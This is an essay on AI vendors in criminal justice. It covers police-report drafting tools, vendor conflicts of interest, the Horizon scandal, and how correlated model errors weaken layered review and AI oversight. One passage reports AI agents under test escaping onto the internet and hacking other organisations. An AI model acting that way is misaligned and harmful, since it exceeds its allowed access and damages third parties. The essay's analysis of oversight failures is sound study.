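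The memo refusing such reports, as EFF quoted it again in December 2025, expressed hope that they would become reliable in the near future. Axon has since offered the King County office the same package that Clackamas bought, and in April 2026 Clark was still deciding. He is more comfortable with tools that find a person in a red jacket or a word in a jail call, because a prosecutor can check the results against the source. He worries more about software that suggests charges or drafts an opening argument. He thinks an office using Brief One would need clear rules on what its summaries are for.

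California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, addresses the missing drafts. It requires police to disclose when they use AI to write all or part of an official report, and to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. While the bill was pending, EFF concluded that Draft One could not comply because it saved no drafts. Police in California can therefore use it lawfully only if they or Axon make sure the first draft is saved. The law covers Stanislaus County, so if police there use AI for a report, the public defender can ask for the draft and compare it with the final version. Utah legislators took up a narrower measure on disclosure. A defender can learn from a disclosure that a model helped write the report, but not which parts it wrote.

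### The time these tools might save

The main argument for the products is that they save time. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes short-staffed departments in Michigan and cites Axon's claim that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report. Axon's chief executive has claimed that AI could free 25% of officers' time, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Halving report time would free that much only if officers spent half their day writing reports, so the 25% figure probably assumes savings from other tools too. In the evidence EFF reviewed, some agencies found no real saving while others were enthusiastic, and results varied even within a single department.

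Axon promises to cut lawyers' work on evidence from hours to minutes. The Stanislaus defender expects, with good reason, to review, transcribe and redact evidence more efficiently. With a searchable transcript, a lawyer could quickly find the moment when an officer reads a suspect his rights, which one defender in Cheong and colleagues' study wanted to do. Sharing evidence through a common platform should also speed up disclosure, since nobody has to copy and deliver discs. But neither county's staff report estimates how many hours the software would save, so neither board could weigh the price against a measured benefit.

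Time spent checking for errors also reduces any saving. Techdirt describes an AI-written police report in Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background. Any reader would notice that error, but a report with "gun" in place of "gum" looks normal, and a lawyer may have to listen to the recording she had hoped to skip in order to catch the mistake.

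### The antitrust case

Howell Township in New Jersey, the city of Baltimore, and Augusta, Maine, accuse Axon of gaining its position unlawfully. Their *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) centres on Axon's purchase in May 2018 of VieVu, its largest competitor in body cameras. VieVu had won New York City's contract by bidding $6.4 million against Axon's $17 million. Axon's average price per camera rose from $169 in 2017, the year before the purchase, to $490 in 2022. A yearly licence for its evidence software rose from $243 in 2017 to $468 in 2020.

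Better cameras could account for part of the price rise. The governments reply that higher production costs cannot explain it, because Axon's profit margin on the hardware also grew, from 10.5% to 42.1%. That is a fair answer on costs, but customers may also pay more for a better camera because they value it more. A court would have to work out what prices would have been if VieVu had stayed independent.

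The complaint also relies on lock-in. It alleges that Axon's contracts can last ten years or more, and that a department that switches vendors has to pay to move its video and retrain its staff. It quotes an executive of VieVu's former owner, Safariland, who described such systems in 2017 as "very difficult to switch out of once you're done". He was selling a rival system at the time, so his remark covered the industry, not just Axon.

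In January 2025 Kirsch dismissed the claims about Tasers, Axon's electric stun weapons, but let the governments seek damages over body cameras. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish that Axon broke the law. He also rejected the argument that the non-compete agreement that came with the sale was automatically illegal, according to MLex's *Axon, Safariland get US antitrust claims trimmed in case over tasers* (2025). By May 2025 the governments had revised their request that the court force Axon to sell VieVu, according to Law360's *Township of Howell, Monmouth County, New Jersey v. Axon Enterprise, Inc*.

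In its quarterly report to investors, Axon (2026) denies all the allegations and lists the case as pending. It describes VieVu as insolvent when it bought the company, and has argued in court that the deal preserved vital services for police. It also points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, dropped its own challenge in October 2023 without imposing conditions. According to *In Re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, the law firm representing Baltimore, the FTC withdrew because Axon was contesting the agency's constitutional authority and the delay had made a timely result unlikely. The FTC stood by its allegations, so its withdrawal is weak evidence for either side.

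The case is about cameras and storage, not AI, but it could affect prosecutors and defenders. The proposed class includes anyone who has bought body camera systems, components or related services such as transcription directly from Axon since May 2018. An office that pays for its own Evidence.com licences might qualify for damages. More competition for police contracts could lower prices, but it could also leave a county's police forces on several platforms. The prosecutor and the public defender would each need an account on every platform unless the platforms exchanged files easily.

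## When the company serves both sides or is itself under scrutiny

Even if it lowered its prices, Axon would still store files for police, prosecutors and the public defenders who oppose them in the same cases. A model developer such as OpenAI can end up in a similar position without a contract with any of them, if the lawyers on both sides and the judge use products that run on its model.

A company that supplies AI models across the justice system can have three conflicts of interest. It may serve opponents and hold material that each wants to keep from the other. It may become a suspect, a litigant or the target of an inquiry before an office that uses its products. It may also be the main source of evidence about whether its own system works. A conflict of interest means only that someone has a reason and the means to act badly. Many people in that position behave well, so claims about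 what companies have done need separate evidence.

### Opponents with the same supplier

No law firm could act for both the prosecution and the defence in the same trial. The American Bar Association's model rules, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer from representing two clients when one is asserting a claim against the other in the same case, even if both clients consent. For most conflicts, the rules also treat all the lawyers in a firm as one lawyer, on the assumption that colleagues share information. The rules protect both the client's secrets and the lawyer's loyalty to the client.

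These rules bind lawyers, not the companies that sell them software. A public defender must take reasonable steps to keep a client's file confidential when she puts it on Axon's platform, while Axon's obligations come mostly from its contract with her office.

Opposing lawyers have long used the same telephone companies, and Westlaw has sold legal research to both sides for decades. But a telephone company only carries a lawyer's words, whereas an AI tool that summarises evidence does some of a junior lawyer's job, because it reads the file and picks out what matters. That is closer to the work the conflict rules cover. Still, neither side has hired the vendor to win its case, and a tool that treats both files alike is not disloyal to either. The case for holding vendors to the same standard as law firms is therefore stronger for confidentiality than for loyalty.

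A British case shows how a court can apply that standard to a supplier that is not a law firm. The accountants KPMG had helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei with a large lawsuit and learned a great deal about his finances. Brunei's investment agency then hired the firm for an investigation that threatened his interests. KPMG set up an information barrier between the two teams, but in *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, stopped the firm from continuing the investigation. The judges required KPMG to show no real risk of a leak, and a barrier improvised within one department did not satisfy them. An AI vendor that permanently separates its customers' accounts might do better. But KPMG had to prove that its barrier worked, whereas a public defender who suspects a leak would have to find evidence of it inside the vendor's systems.

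Information from one customer's questions does not normally carry over into a model's answers to another customer. The model's parameters change only when the developer retrains it, and each answer draws only on those parameters and the material the software supplies with the question. A defender's notes could still reach a prosecutor if the company trained a later model on them, if a faulty permission let the prosecutor's account search them, or if an employee read them and passed them on. Contracts can rule out the training, but sometimes only if the customer opts out, as the Stanislaus defender's office must do to stay out of the product-development programme.

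There appears to be no public case of an AI product leaking a defender's secrets to a prosecutor, so for now the harm is only a possibility. Such a leak would be hard to detect, because the defender might notice only that the prosecutor had prepared unusually well for one of the defence's arguments.

A vendor could also favour one side by selling it a better model. The principle of equality of arms forbids a trial in which one side is at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. It does not require equal budgets, and prosecutors can already outspend many public defenders on experts. With AI, though, the developer also decides who can use which model. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the Commission its latest model in May 2026, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide access to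 its Mythos system. The Commission wanted access to monitor the models' release and address security concerns, not for litigation, but a developer that can withhold a model from a regulator can also withhold one from a public defender.

Some vendors sell only to judges. In March 2026, Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot with one of them, a start-up called Learned Hand. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the company says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its AI tool. A vendor that doesn't sell to the parties avoids this conflict in its own product, but the conflict could return if the lawyers' tools run on the same foundation model as the judges' tool.

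Vendors that serve both sides may still care more about one of them. In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley and Yu (2026) argue that companies selling to police want to show that their products lead to arrests and convictions, and gain no marketing advantage when people go free. This gives a company a reason to improve the tools that find evidence of guilt before the ones that find weaknesses in it. Finding out whether any company has done so would require comparing the tools on the same cases.

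Sharing a supplier can also help the weaker side. The Stanislaus defender's office now has much of the software that prosecutors use. A vendor that sold only to police and prosecutors would avoid the conflict but leave defenders worse equipped.

### Police who investigate their own supplier

Axon and Flock, which makes licence plate readers, both want to provide what they call an operating system for police departments, which would bring cameras, emergency calls, drones and records together on one company's platform. Motorola Solutions has similar ambitions. Stanley and Yu ask how a department that depends on such a platform could investigate the company behind it. If a detective suspected one of the vendor's executives of fraud, her searches, notes and interview recordings might all be on the vendor's servers.

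These companies have hundreds or thousands of employees, and the police may one day suspect any of them, not just an executive, of a serious crime. Stanley and Yu add that a vendor might want to see what information the police hold on a competitor, a critical journalist, a regulator or a union organising its staff.

Vendors answer with contracts, access logs and limits on their own employees. Axon promises not to access data without the customer's explicit authorisation, and says only a small, monitored team of system administrators has access. Flock says its employees see customer data only in "tightly controlled, audited circumstances" for support or maintenance.

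A contract lets a police force sue or leave if it discovers a breach. Stanley and Yu consider discovery nearly impossible, because a company that builds and maintains software can also give itself access that leaves no trace the customer can see. This is slightly too pessimistic, since employees sometimes report misconduct and a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. But both usually happen late, and a court needs some reason for suspicion before it will act.

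Access logs are useful if the people they might expose cannot change them. A vendor that keeps the only log could leave out an entry. Hashes have the same problem. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. A police force that keeps its own copy of the hash can detect tampering, but a vendor that stores both the file and the hash could replace them together. Internal barriers can stop a curious employee, but senior managers may have the authority to lift them.

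The best evidence against relying on such promises comes from Dunwoody, Georgia. A resident used open records requests to obtain documents about Flock, which supplied cameras there. According to Stanley and Yu, the documents indicated that Flock's employees had unrestricted access to live video and regularly watched it. The feeds included the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. This is evidence of an intrusion on the people filmed, but it does not show that anyone at Flock used police data to obstruct an investigation.

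The cloud company that hosts the platform may also have access. Axon and Flock store customer data with Amazon, and Amazon commonly manages the decryption keys. The FBI's security policy recommends against giving a cloud provider access to the keys but permits it. A detective investigating Amazon could therefore be storing the case file on Amazon's own computers, protected mainly by the company's promises and its controls on staff. Keeping the keys solely with the police would remove much of this risk, but it would limit what cloud software can do with the data.

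Stanley and Yu also suggest that a vendor could adjust its AI to miss evidence against certain people, but they give no example of this. The ACLU campaigns against much police surveillance, and many of the paper's examples of corporate misuse, such as an Uber executive talking in 2014 about researching journalists' private lives, come from other industries. The public evidence on this conflict includes improper access at one vendor but no case of a supplier interfering with an investigation of itself.

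### Regulators and the companies they buy from

Governments are now investigating two of the companies whose models they use. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the internet and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. The Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

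In the United States, the FTC has been examining possible harm to consumers. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company received about 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

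As a federal agency, the FTC could have taken the one-dollar deals. It is unclear whether its investigators or the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, use either company's models. If they do, the companies might learn what the investigators are asking, or the models might describe their makers too favourably.

Arrangements elsewhere in the EU show that this is a realistic concern. In October 2024, the European Commission announced GPT@EC, an assistant that lets staff choose among several models, including OpenAI models accessed through Microsoft's cloud (*Commission launches new general purpose AI tool*, 2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses it too. A public notice allows EDPS staff to use the assistant for enforcement, investigations and audits (EDPS, 2026). An EDPS investigator looking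 into an institution's use of an OpenAI product could therefore ask an OpenAI model to summarise the file.

The notice sets out unusually strong protection for what staff type. The contract restricts the cloud companies' access to prompts and answers, which their machines process without storing. The provider would normally scan conversations for abuse, but that feature is turned off and a scanner on the Commission's own servers does the job instead. Staff can also avoid the outside cloud by choosing a model that runs on those servers. Turning off storage and the provider's scanning protects the material better than a promise not to look at it, although the EDPS still has to trust that the settings work as described.

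None of this shows whether a model treats its maker fairly. A regulator could test that by giving the model the same file twice, once with the companies' names swapped, and comparing the summaries. The test would miss some bias if other details identified the companies. The EDPS requires its staff to review the output before using it and forbids automated decisions with serious effects on people. A reviewer could catch a slanted summary after reading the file, but probably not if they read only the summary.

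GPT@EC creates a similar conflict without a private vendor. The Commission runs the tool, and the EDPS, which supervises the Commission, uses it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Commission and other bodies, has also taken part in a pilot, according to the Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*. The Commission keeps audit logs of the EDPS's chats for a year, but according to the EDPS notice, encryption prevents anyone, including system administrators, from reading the content.

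Lawmakers may also soon use a company's model to rewrite a law that regulates the company. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* describes a planned platform with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French developer Mistral. Committee chairs had complained that members and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments.

No public evidence so far shows that a company has used its models to influence or spy on an inquiry into itself. However, Anthropic has warned investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to changes in how the company designs its models. An agency that relied on those models would be deciding a case that could affect its own work.

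### A judge who uses a party's model

Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code, quoted in *Gage v. Banner Health* (US District Court for the District of Arizona), requires a federal judge to step aside, or recuse, if someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality or if the judge has a financial interest in a party. Owning a single share is enough, and the parties cannot agree to ignore it. Owning an ordinary mutual fund that holds the shares does not count. Curi reports that Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors in October 2026. A judge who buys one must recuse from any case in which the company is a party.

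The law is much less clear about a judge who owns no shares but uses a party's model. This is likely to come up, because ChatGPT is already among the AI tools that federal judges use most. Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026) reports that some judges in San Diego use ChatGPT and Claude for tasks such as checking the arithmetic in child support orders.

No US rule or ruling appears to settle the question. U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2019) lists advisory opinions on owning shares in a party's parent company and on being a customer of a utility, but its February 2019 index predates today's AI tools and has no entry for AI. Browning (2025) argues that judges' use of generative AI raises issues under several provisions of the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, even in states whose ethics bodies have not addressed it. A federal appeals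 court came closer in 2026, when it warned in a footnote quoted by JetStream Security that the public must not come to believe judges hand their judgment over to AI tools. The footnote was about AI in general and did not discuss whose model a judge uses.

In February 2026, Trina Thompson, a federal judge in San Francisco, recused herself from a copyright suit by authors against Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies. She wrote in her order only that she found herself disqualified, according to Daily Journal's *Judge recuses in authors' copyright suit against AI companies* (2026). The reason could have been shares, a relative's job or something else, so her recusal doesn't show whether a judge who uses a party's AI model should step aside.

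D.C. Courts' Advisory Committee on Judicial Conduct's *Recusal of a Judge Because of a Relationship with a Financial Institution* (2012) advises judges in Washington, D.C., that they can usually hear a case involving the bank that holds their account or mortgage. Millions of people have such accounts on the same terms, and no reasonable observer would expect a judge to favour the bank because of one. By the same reasoning, a judge with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription could hear a case against OpenAI.

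The committee made exceptions that would matter more for AI. It said a judge should step aside if the ruling could change the terms of the judge's own loan, or if the judge is about to renegotiate that loan. A judge in a court that depends on Claude would be in a similar position if a party asked for an order taking Claude off the market. So might a judge who manages the court's budget and is negotiating the next contract with the vendor. The D.C. committee also recounts Utah Judiciary's *Formal Opinion 96-1* (1996), in which the state's Judicial Council considered a special banking programme for judges under a contract between a bank and the courts. The Council decided that judges could not take part in a deal for judges alone. A court's AI licence is for official work, so it gives judges less personal benefit than cheap banking. It could still look bad if a company offered the courts much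 better terms than anyone else and then appeared before them.

An AI model that summarises evidence for a judge in a case about the company that makes it is less like a bank than like a law clerk who has accepted a job with one of the lawyers' firms, because the clerk also helps the judge think the case through. Federal judges usually keep such a clerk off that firm's cases and continue to hear those cases themselves. A judge could likewise avoid using a party's model in that party's case and tell both sides. According to the D.C. committee's opinion, a judge should disclose anything the lawyers might reasonably consider relevant to recusal, even if the judge sees no need to step aside.

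This solution works only if the judge can do the job without the model. If every judge in a court relied on one company's models, sending the case to a colleague would not help. The rule of necessity lets a judge hear a case if every available judge would have the same conflict, according to the guide to section 455 by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. A court wholly dependent on one vendor might have to use that rule whenever the vendor was sued. No public case yet shows a judge favouring a company because of its model.

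### The Post Office and Fujitsu's Horizon system

Serious harm followed when British courts relied on a supplier's account of its own software. The software was Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the difference and often accused the sub-postmaster of theft or false accounting.

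In England and Wales the Post Office could act as victim, police and prosecutor. Its own investigators gathered the evidence, and its own lawyers brought private prosecutions. Public prosecutors brought some of the cases, including those in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

Fujitsu also had several roles. It had built the system and held the detailed transaction records, and its staff explained those records to the courts. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu did not prosecute sub-postmasters itself but controlled important technical evidence that the prosecutions depended on.

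Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution about how Horizon worked. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Three years later, a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had known of faults in Horizon and failed to disclose them, in breach of his duties to the court as an expert witness. The engineer told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood those duties, but even if he had, he would still have been testifying about his own employer's product.

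English law made such evidence hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed that requirement, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it does not. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the computer, but a sub-postmaster who doubted Horizon needed records of its faults, which belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat material that software produces.

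Counts of the convictions vary. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* gives about 1,000 people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in conviction. That would leave around 940 to 950 convictions. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report* gives a lower figure, "over 700", which usually refers to people the Post Office itself prosecuted. Many others were suspended or paid back money they did not owe.

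Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the early version of the Horizon software was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Fraser was so concerned about evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases that he referred the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

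The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Clearing everyone through individual appeals would have taken years, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024. The Act quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland passed its own law. This was an extraordinary step because legislators were overturning court verdicts. The Act left out about 100 sub-postmasters whom the benefits department had prosecuted with the Post Office's support. The department has been slow to review these cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

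The public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. In July 2025 it published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to those affected and their compensation. According to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*, Williams found that Post Office executives knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors but still maintained that it was accurate. City AM reports that managers at Fujitsu also knew about the flaws. Williams saw a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

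The inquiry has not yet given its final view of who was to blame. In July 2026, five volumes were still unpublished while Williams gave the people and companies he criticises a chance to respond. By then the government had paid about £1.6 billion in compensation, according to BTW Media. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised for its role and said it was discussing a contribution. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that a parliamentary committee told the company to make an interim payment immediately. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that police are also investigating Fujitsu's involvement, and the company has already lost government business.

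The Post Office itself has found it harder to leave Horizon. In June 2026, more than six years after Fraser's judgment, it still had not signed part of the contract to replace the system, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). An institution can lose all trust in a supplier's system and still need it for daily operations.

The Horizon case shows that a supplier's assurances about its own system can contribute to wrongful convictions on a large scale. The Post Office also contributed by choosing to prosecute, withholding information and continuing after it had reason to stop. Unlike the Post Office, a police force that buys AI is not normally the victim of the crimes it investigates, and a separate prosecutor decides whether to charge. Defence lawyers also usually have a recording to compare with an AI-written police report,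 whereas sub-postmasters had little to check Horizon's figures against.

The similarity is greater when nobody outside the company can establish what its software did, as can happen when Draft One's drafts are not saved. If a defendant disputed a report written from one of those drafts, the obvious expert on how the product works would be an Axon employee.

### Assessors whom the vendor pays

Outside assessors can reduce the need to take a company's word, as long as they are independent of it. The FedRAMP security review relies on private firms to check cloud companies' claims. Dudley reports that the cloud companies pay these assessors. An assessor that finds too many problems could lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

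Companies pay their own FedRAMP assessors, much as they pay the auditors who check their accounts. The arrangement can work if someone checks the auditor's work and punishes carelessness, and FedRAMP's staff do review the assessors' reports. But Dudley notes that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team targeted the office early on, which makes that review less dependable. The payments are evidence of a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that any assessor approved an unsafe service.

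A security assessment also covers only part of what a court needs to know. It checks whether intruders can get at the data, but not whether a model summarises it accurately, so a product could pass the strictest security review and still produce a summary that changes "gum" to "gun".

Vendors can also make independent testing difficult. Stanley and Yu report that Flock has prevented IPVM, a company that tests security equipment, from evaluating its products. IPVM cannot simply buy a camera and test it, because Flock controls each one through the cloud. Police and prosecutors have also resisted giving defendants information about such technology, arguing that it is a company's trade secret. A defence expert who wanted to measure how often a police product mishears suspects might therefore need the vendor's permission or a court order.

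## Why a second opinion from the same model catches fewer errors

A vendor's model can weaken the checks between offices by making the same mistake in all of them, such as writing "gun" for "gum". This can happen even if the vendor has no conflict of interest, nobody behaves badly, and no software breakdown spreads from office to office.

Such mistakes are correlated errors, which two models or reviewers make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The harm they do depends on how often the reviewers err on the same case.

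### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a prosecutor, a defender and a judge each review a file that contains an error, and each has a probability *q* of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is *q* × *q* × *q*. Now suppose that on a share *c* of cases they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty transcript. On those cases the chance that everyone misses the error is simply *q*. For *n* reviewers, the overall chance is:

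*Chance that everyone misses the error = cq + (1 − c)qⁿ*

If each reviewer misses one error in ten, three independent reviewers together miss only 1 in 1,000. If they always reach the same result on half of all cases and judge the rest independently, they miss about 1 in 20. If they reach the same result on every case, they miss 1 in 10, which is no better than one reviewer.

| Share of cases on which reviewers move together (*c*) | Two reviewers all miss | Three reviewers all miss | Ten reviewers all miss |
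|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even slight dependence (*c* = 0.1) makes three reviewers miss about eleven times as many errors as they would if they were independent. Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because the chance that they all miss an error can never fall below *cq*.

A better model helps, but it has to be much better to make up for lost independence. Three independent reviewers who each miss one error in five will together miss 1 in 125. If all three relied completely on one model, that model would have to miss fewer than 1 in 125 to do better. A model may achieve that on some narrow tasks, such as finding a date in a document, but it is a demanding standard for judging whether a witness's account makes sense.

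*c* can be measured. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, it is the correlation between their misses. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 errors in a set of files and each of two tools misses 100 of them. If their misses were independent, the tools would have about 10 in common. If they have 55 in common, *c* is (55 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 0.5.

The formula simplifies how real reviewers behave. They differ in skill, and some errors are so subtle that an experienced prosecutor and an experienced defender would both overlook them, so *c* was above zero long before AI. The formula also assumes that the reviewer didn't make the error. If the model that wrote the police report also reviews it, it has to find a mistake it already made on the same recording, and it is probably much more likely to miss that mistake than an average one.

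### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It compares more than 350 models, using data from two public leaderboards that test many models on the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

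On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, their answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

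Some of this agreement comes from the exam questions, which often include a wrong answer that would tempt people too, so random guessing is a low baseline for comparison. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's.

The 60% and 42% rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, so neither is the *c* of the formula, which measures how often they fail on the same cases. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time they both failed and still rarely fail together. The questions are also very different from the work of a justice office, where a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong without a list of options.

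Coming from the same company had a small effect. Two models from the same company were about 2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer on Helm, and about 7 points more likely on the Hugging Face leaderboard, than two models from different companies. The researchers allowed for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for other features such as shared design. In a smaller test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, sharing a company made no clear difference.

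Accuracy was a more consistent predictor of shared mistakes. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

The 2 to 7 point figure comes from comparing different models from one company with models from different companies. Offices that run the same model should share far more errors. When two closely related Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A police force and a prosecutor's office using the same version of GPT would be closer to that rate than to the average for different models from one company, though different instructions and source documents would make their errors match somewhat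 less often.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as their capability rose, using a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so simple agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For two equally accurate reviewers and a task with only two outcomes, such as catching or missing an error, the measure reduces to *c*. There appears to be no public measurement of it for legal work.

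If the trend continues, more accurate models could leave the combined check no stronger. Suppose, as an illustration, that a new generation of models halves each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 5%, while *c* doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Three reviewers together would miss about 3% of errors both before and after. An office therefore can't judge the safety of a shared model from its accuracy alone.

### A different kind of model with the same blind spots

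The models in those two studies are now old. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested much newer ones on marking work against a rubric, or list of criteria (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). They compared three ordinary language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. People had already marked all the material, which included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

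The researchers had expected decision models and language models to make different mistakes. They took the 84 errors on which Jev, a decision model, had reported the most confidence and checked how the three language models had marked the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. When the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive language model, 94.8% of verdicts still repeated Jev's errors.

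The 96% figure overstates the general overlap because the researchers selected the most confident errors, where repetition was highest. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the type of material. Among items marked by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, but the people had disagreed with each other on 62 of them, so some of the models' answers may have been reasonable rather than wrong. However, a busy office is least likely to seek a second opinion on confident mistakes.

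Shared training may explain part of the overlap. The Decider's developers built it on an open-weight model from Alibaba, and their published code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the training examples. A buyer who chose the Decider to avoid OpenAI could therefore still get a model with some of the same tendencies as OpenAI's. Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data.

### What more models add

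In the same study, a second model improved accuracy very little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model marked everything and passed only doubtful cases to a language model. With the language models from the first comparison, the best version of this system beat the best single model by 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for doubt. Voting among several models was not reliably more accurate than using the most accurate one alone. The two-stage system saved money because it used the expensive model less often.

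Voting among models did better in earlier work by Verga and colleagues, cited by Rao and Callison-Burch, which found that a panel of smaller models from different vendors can reduce bias. A panel's gain depends on whether its members fail on different cases, so a result from one task may not hold for another.

Giving one model several roles seems to add even less. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, checking each of 300 factual claims once, was right on 186. A "Tribunal" built from the same model was right on 164, partly because it declined to decide 132 of the claims. A vote among five readings by the same model beat a single reading by about three percentage points. Caution can be useful in a court, where "not proven" may be the right answer, so the Tribunal's low score doesn't make it worthless. But a product that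 runs a prosecutor agent, a defender agent and a judge agent on one model does not give a defendant three independent opinions.

The evidence indicates that relying on one vendor weakens the check, most of all when every office runs the same model. Buying from several vendors restores some independence, but less than one might expect from the number of companies. Suppose three offices using one model have a *c* of 0.6, and moving to three vendors lowers it to 0.4. If each office misses one error in ten, the share of errors that all three miss falls from about 6% to about 4%. That would prevent a third of these failures, which could matter a great deal to the people affected. The remaining 4% is still about 40 times the 0.1% that an official would expect if they assumed that three vendors meant three independent reviews.

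### Models that mark their own work

A shared model may also rate its own writing too highly. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Researchers call the grading model a "judge", but "grader" avoids confusion with judges in court.

Part of the problem follows from correlated errors. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's best Helm model as the key for marking other models. A model got credit whenever it made the same mistake as the grader, so every grader overrated models weaker than itself, often most of all those from its own company. If a court used a vendor's best model to test the vendor's cheaper one in its clerks' software, the cheaper model would probably look better than it was.

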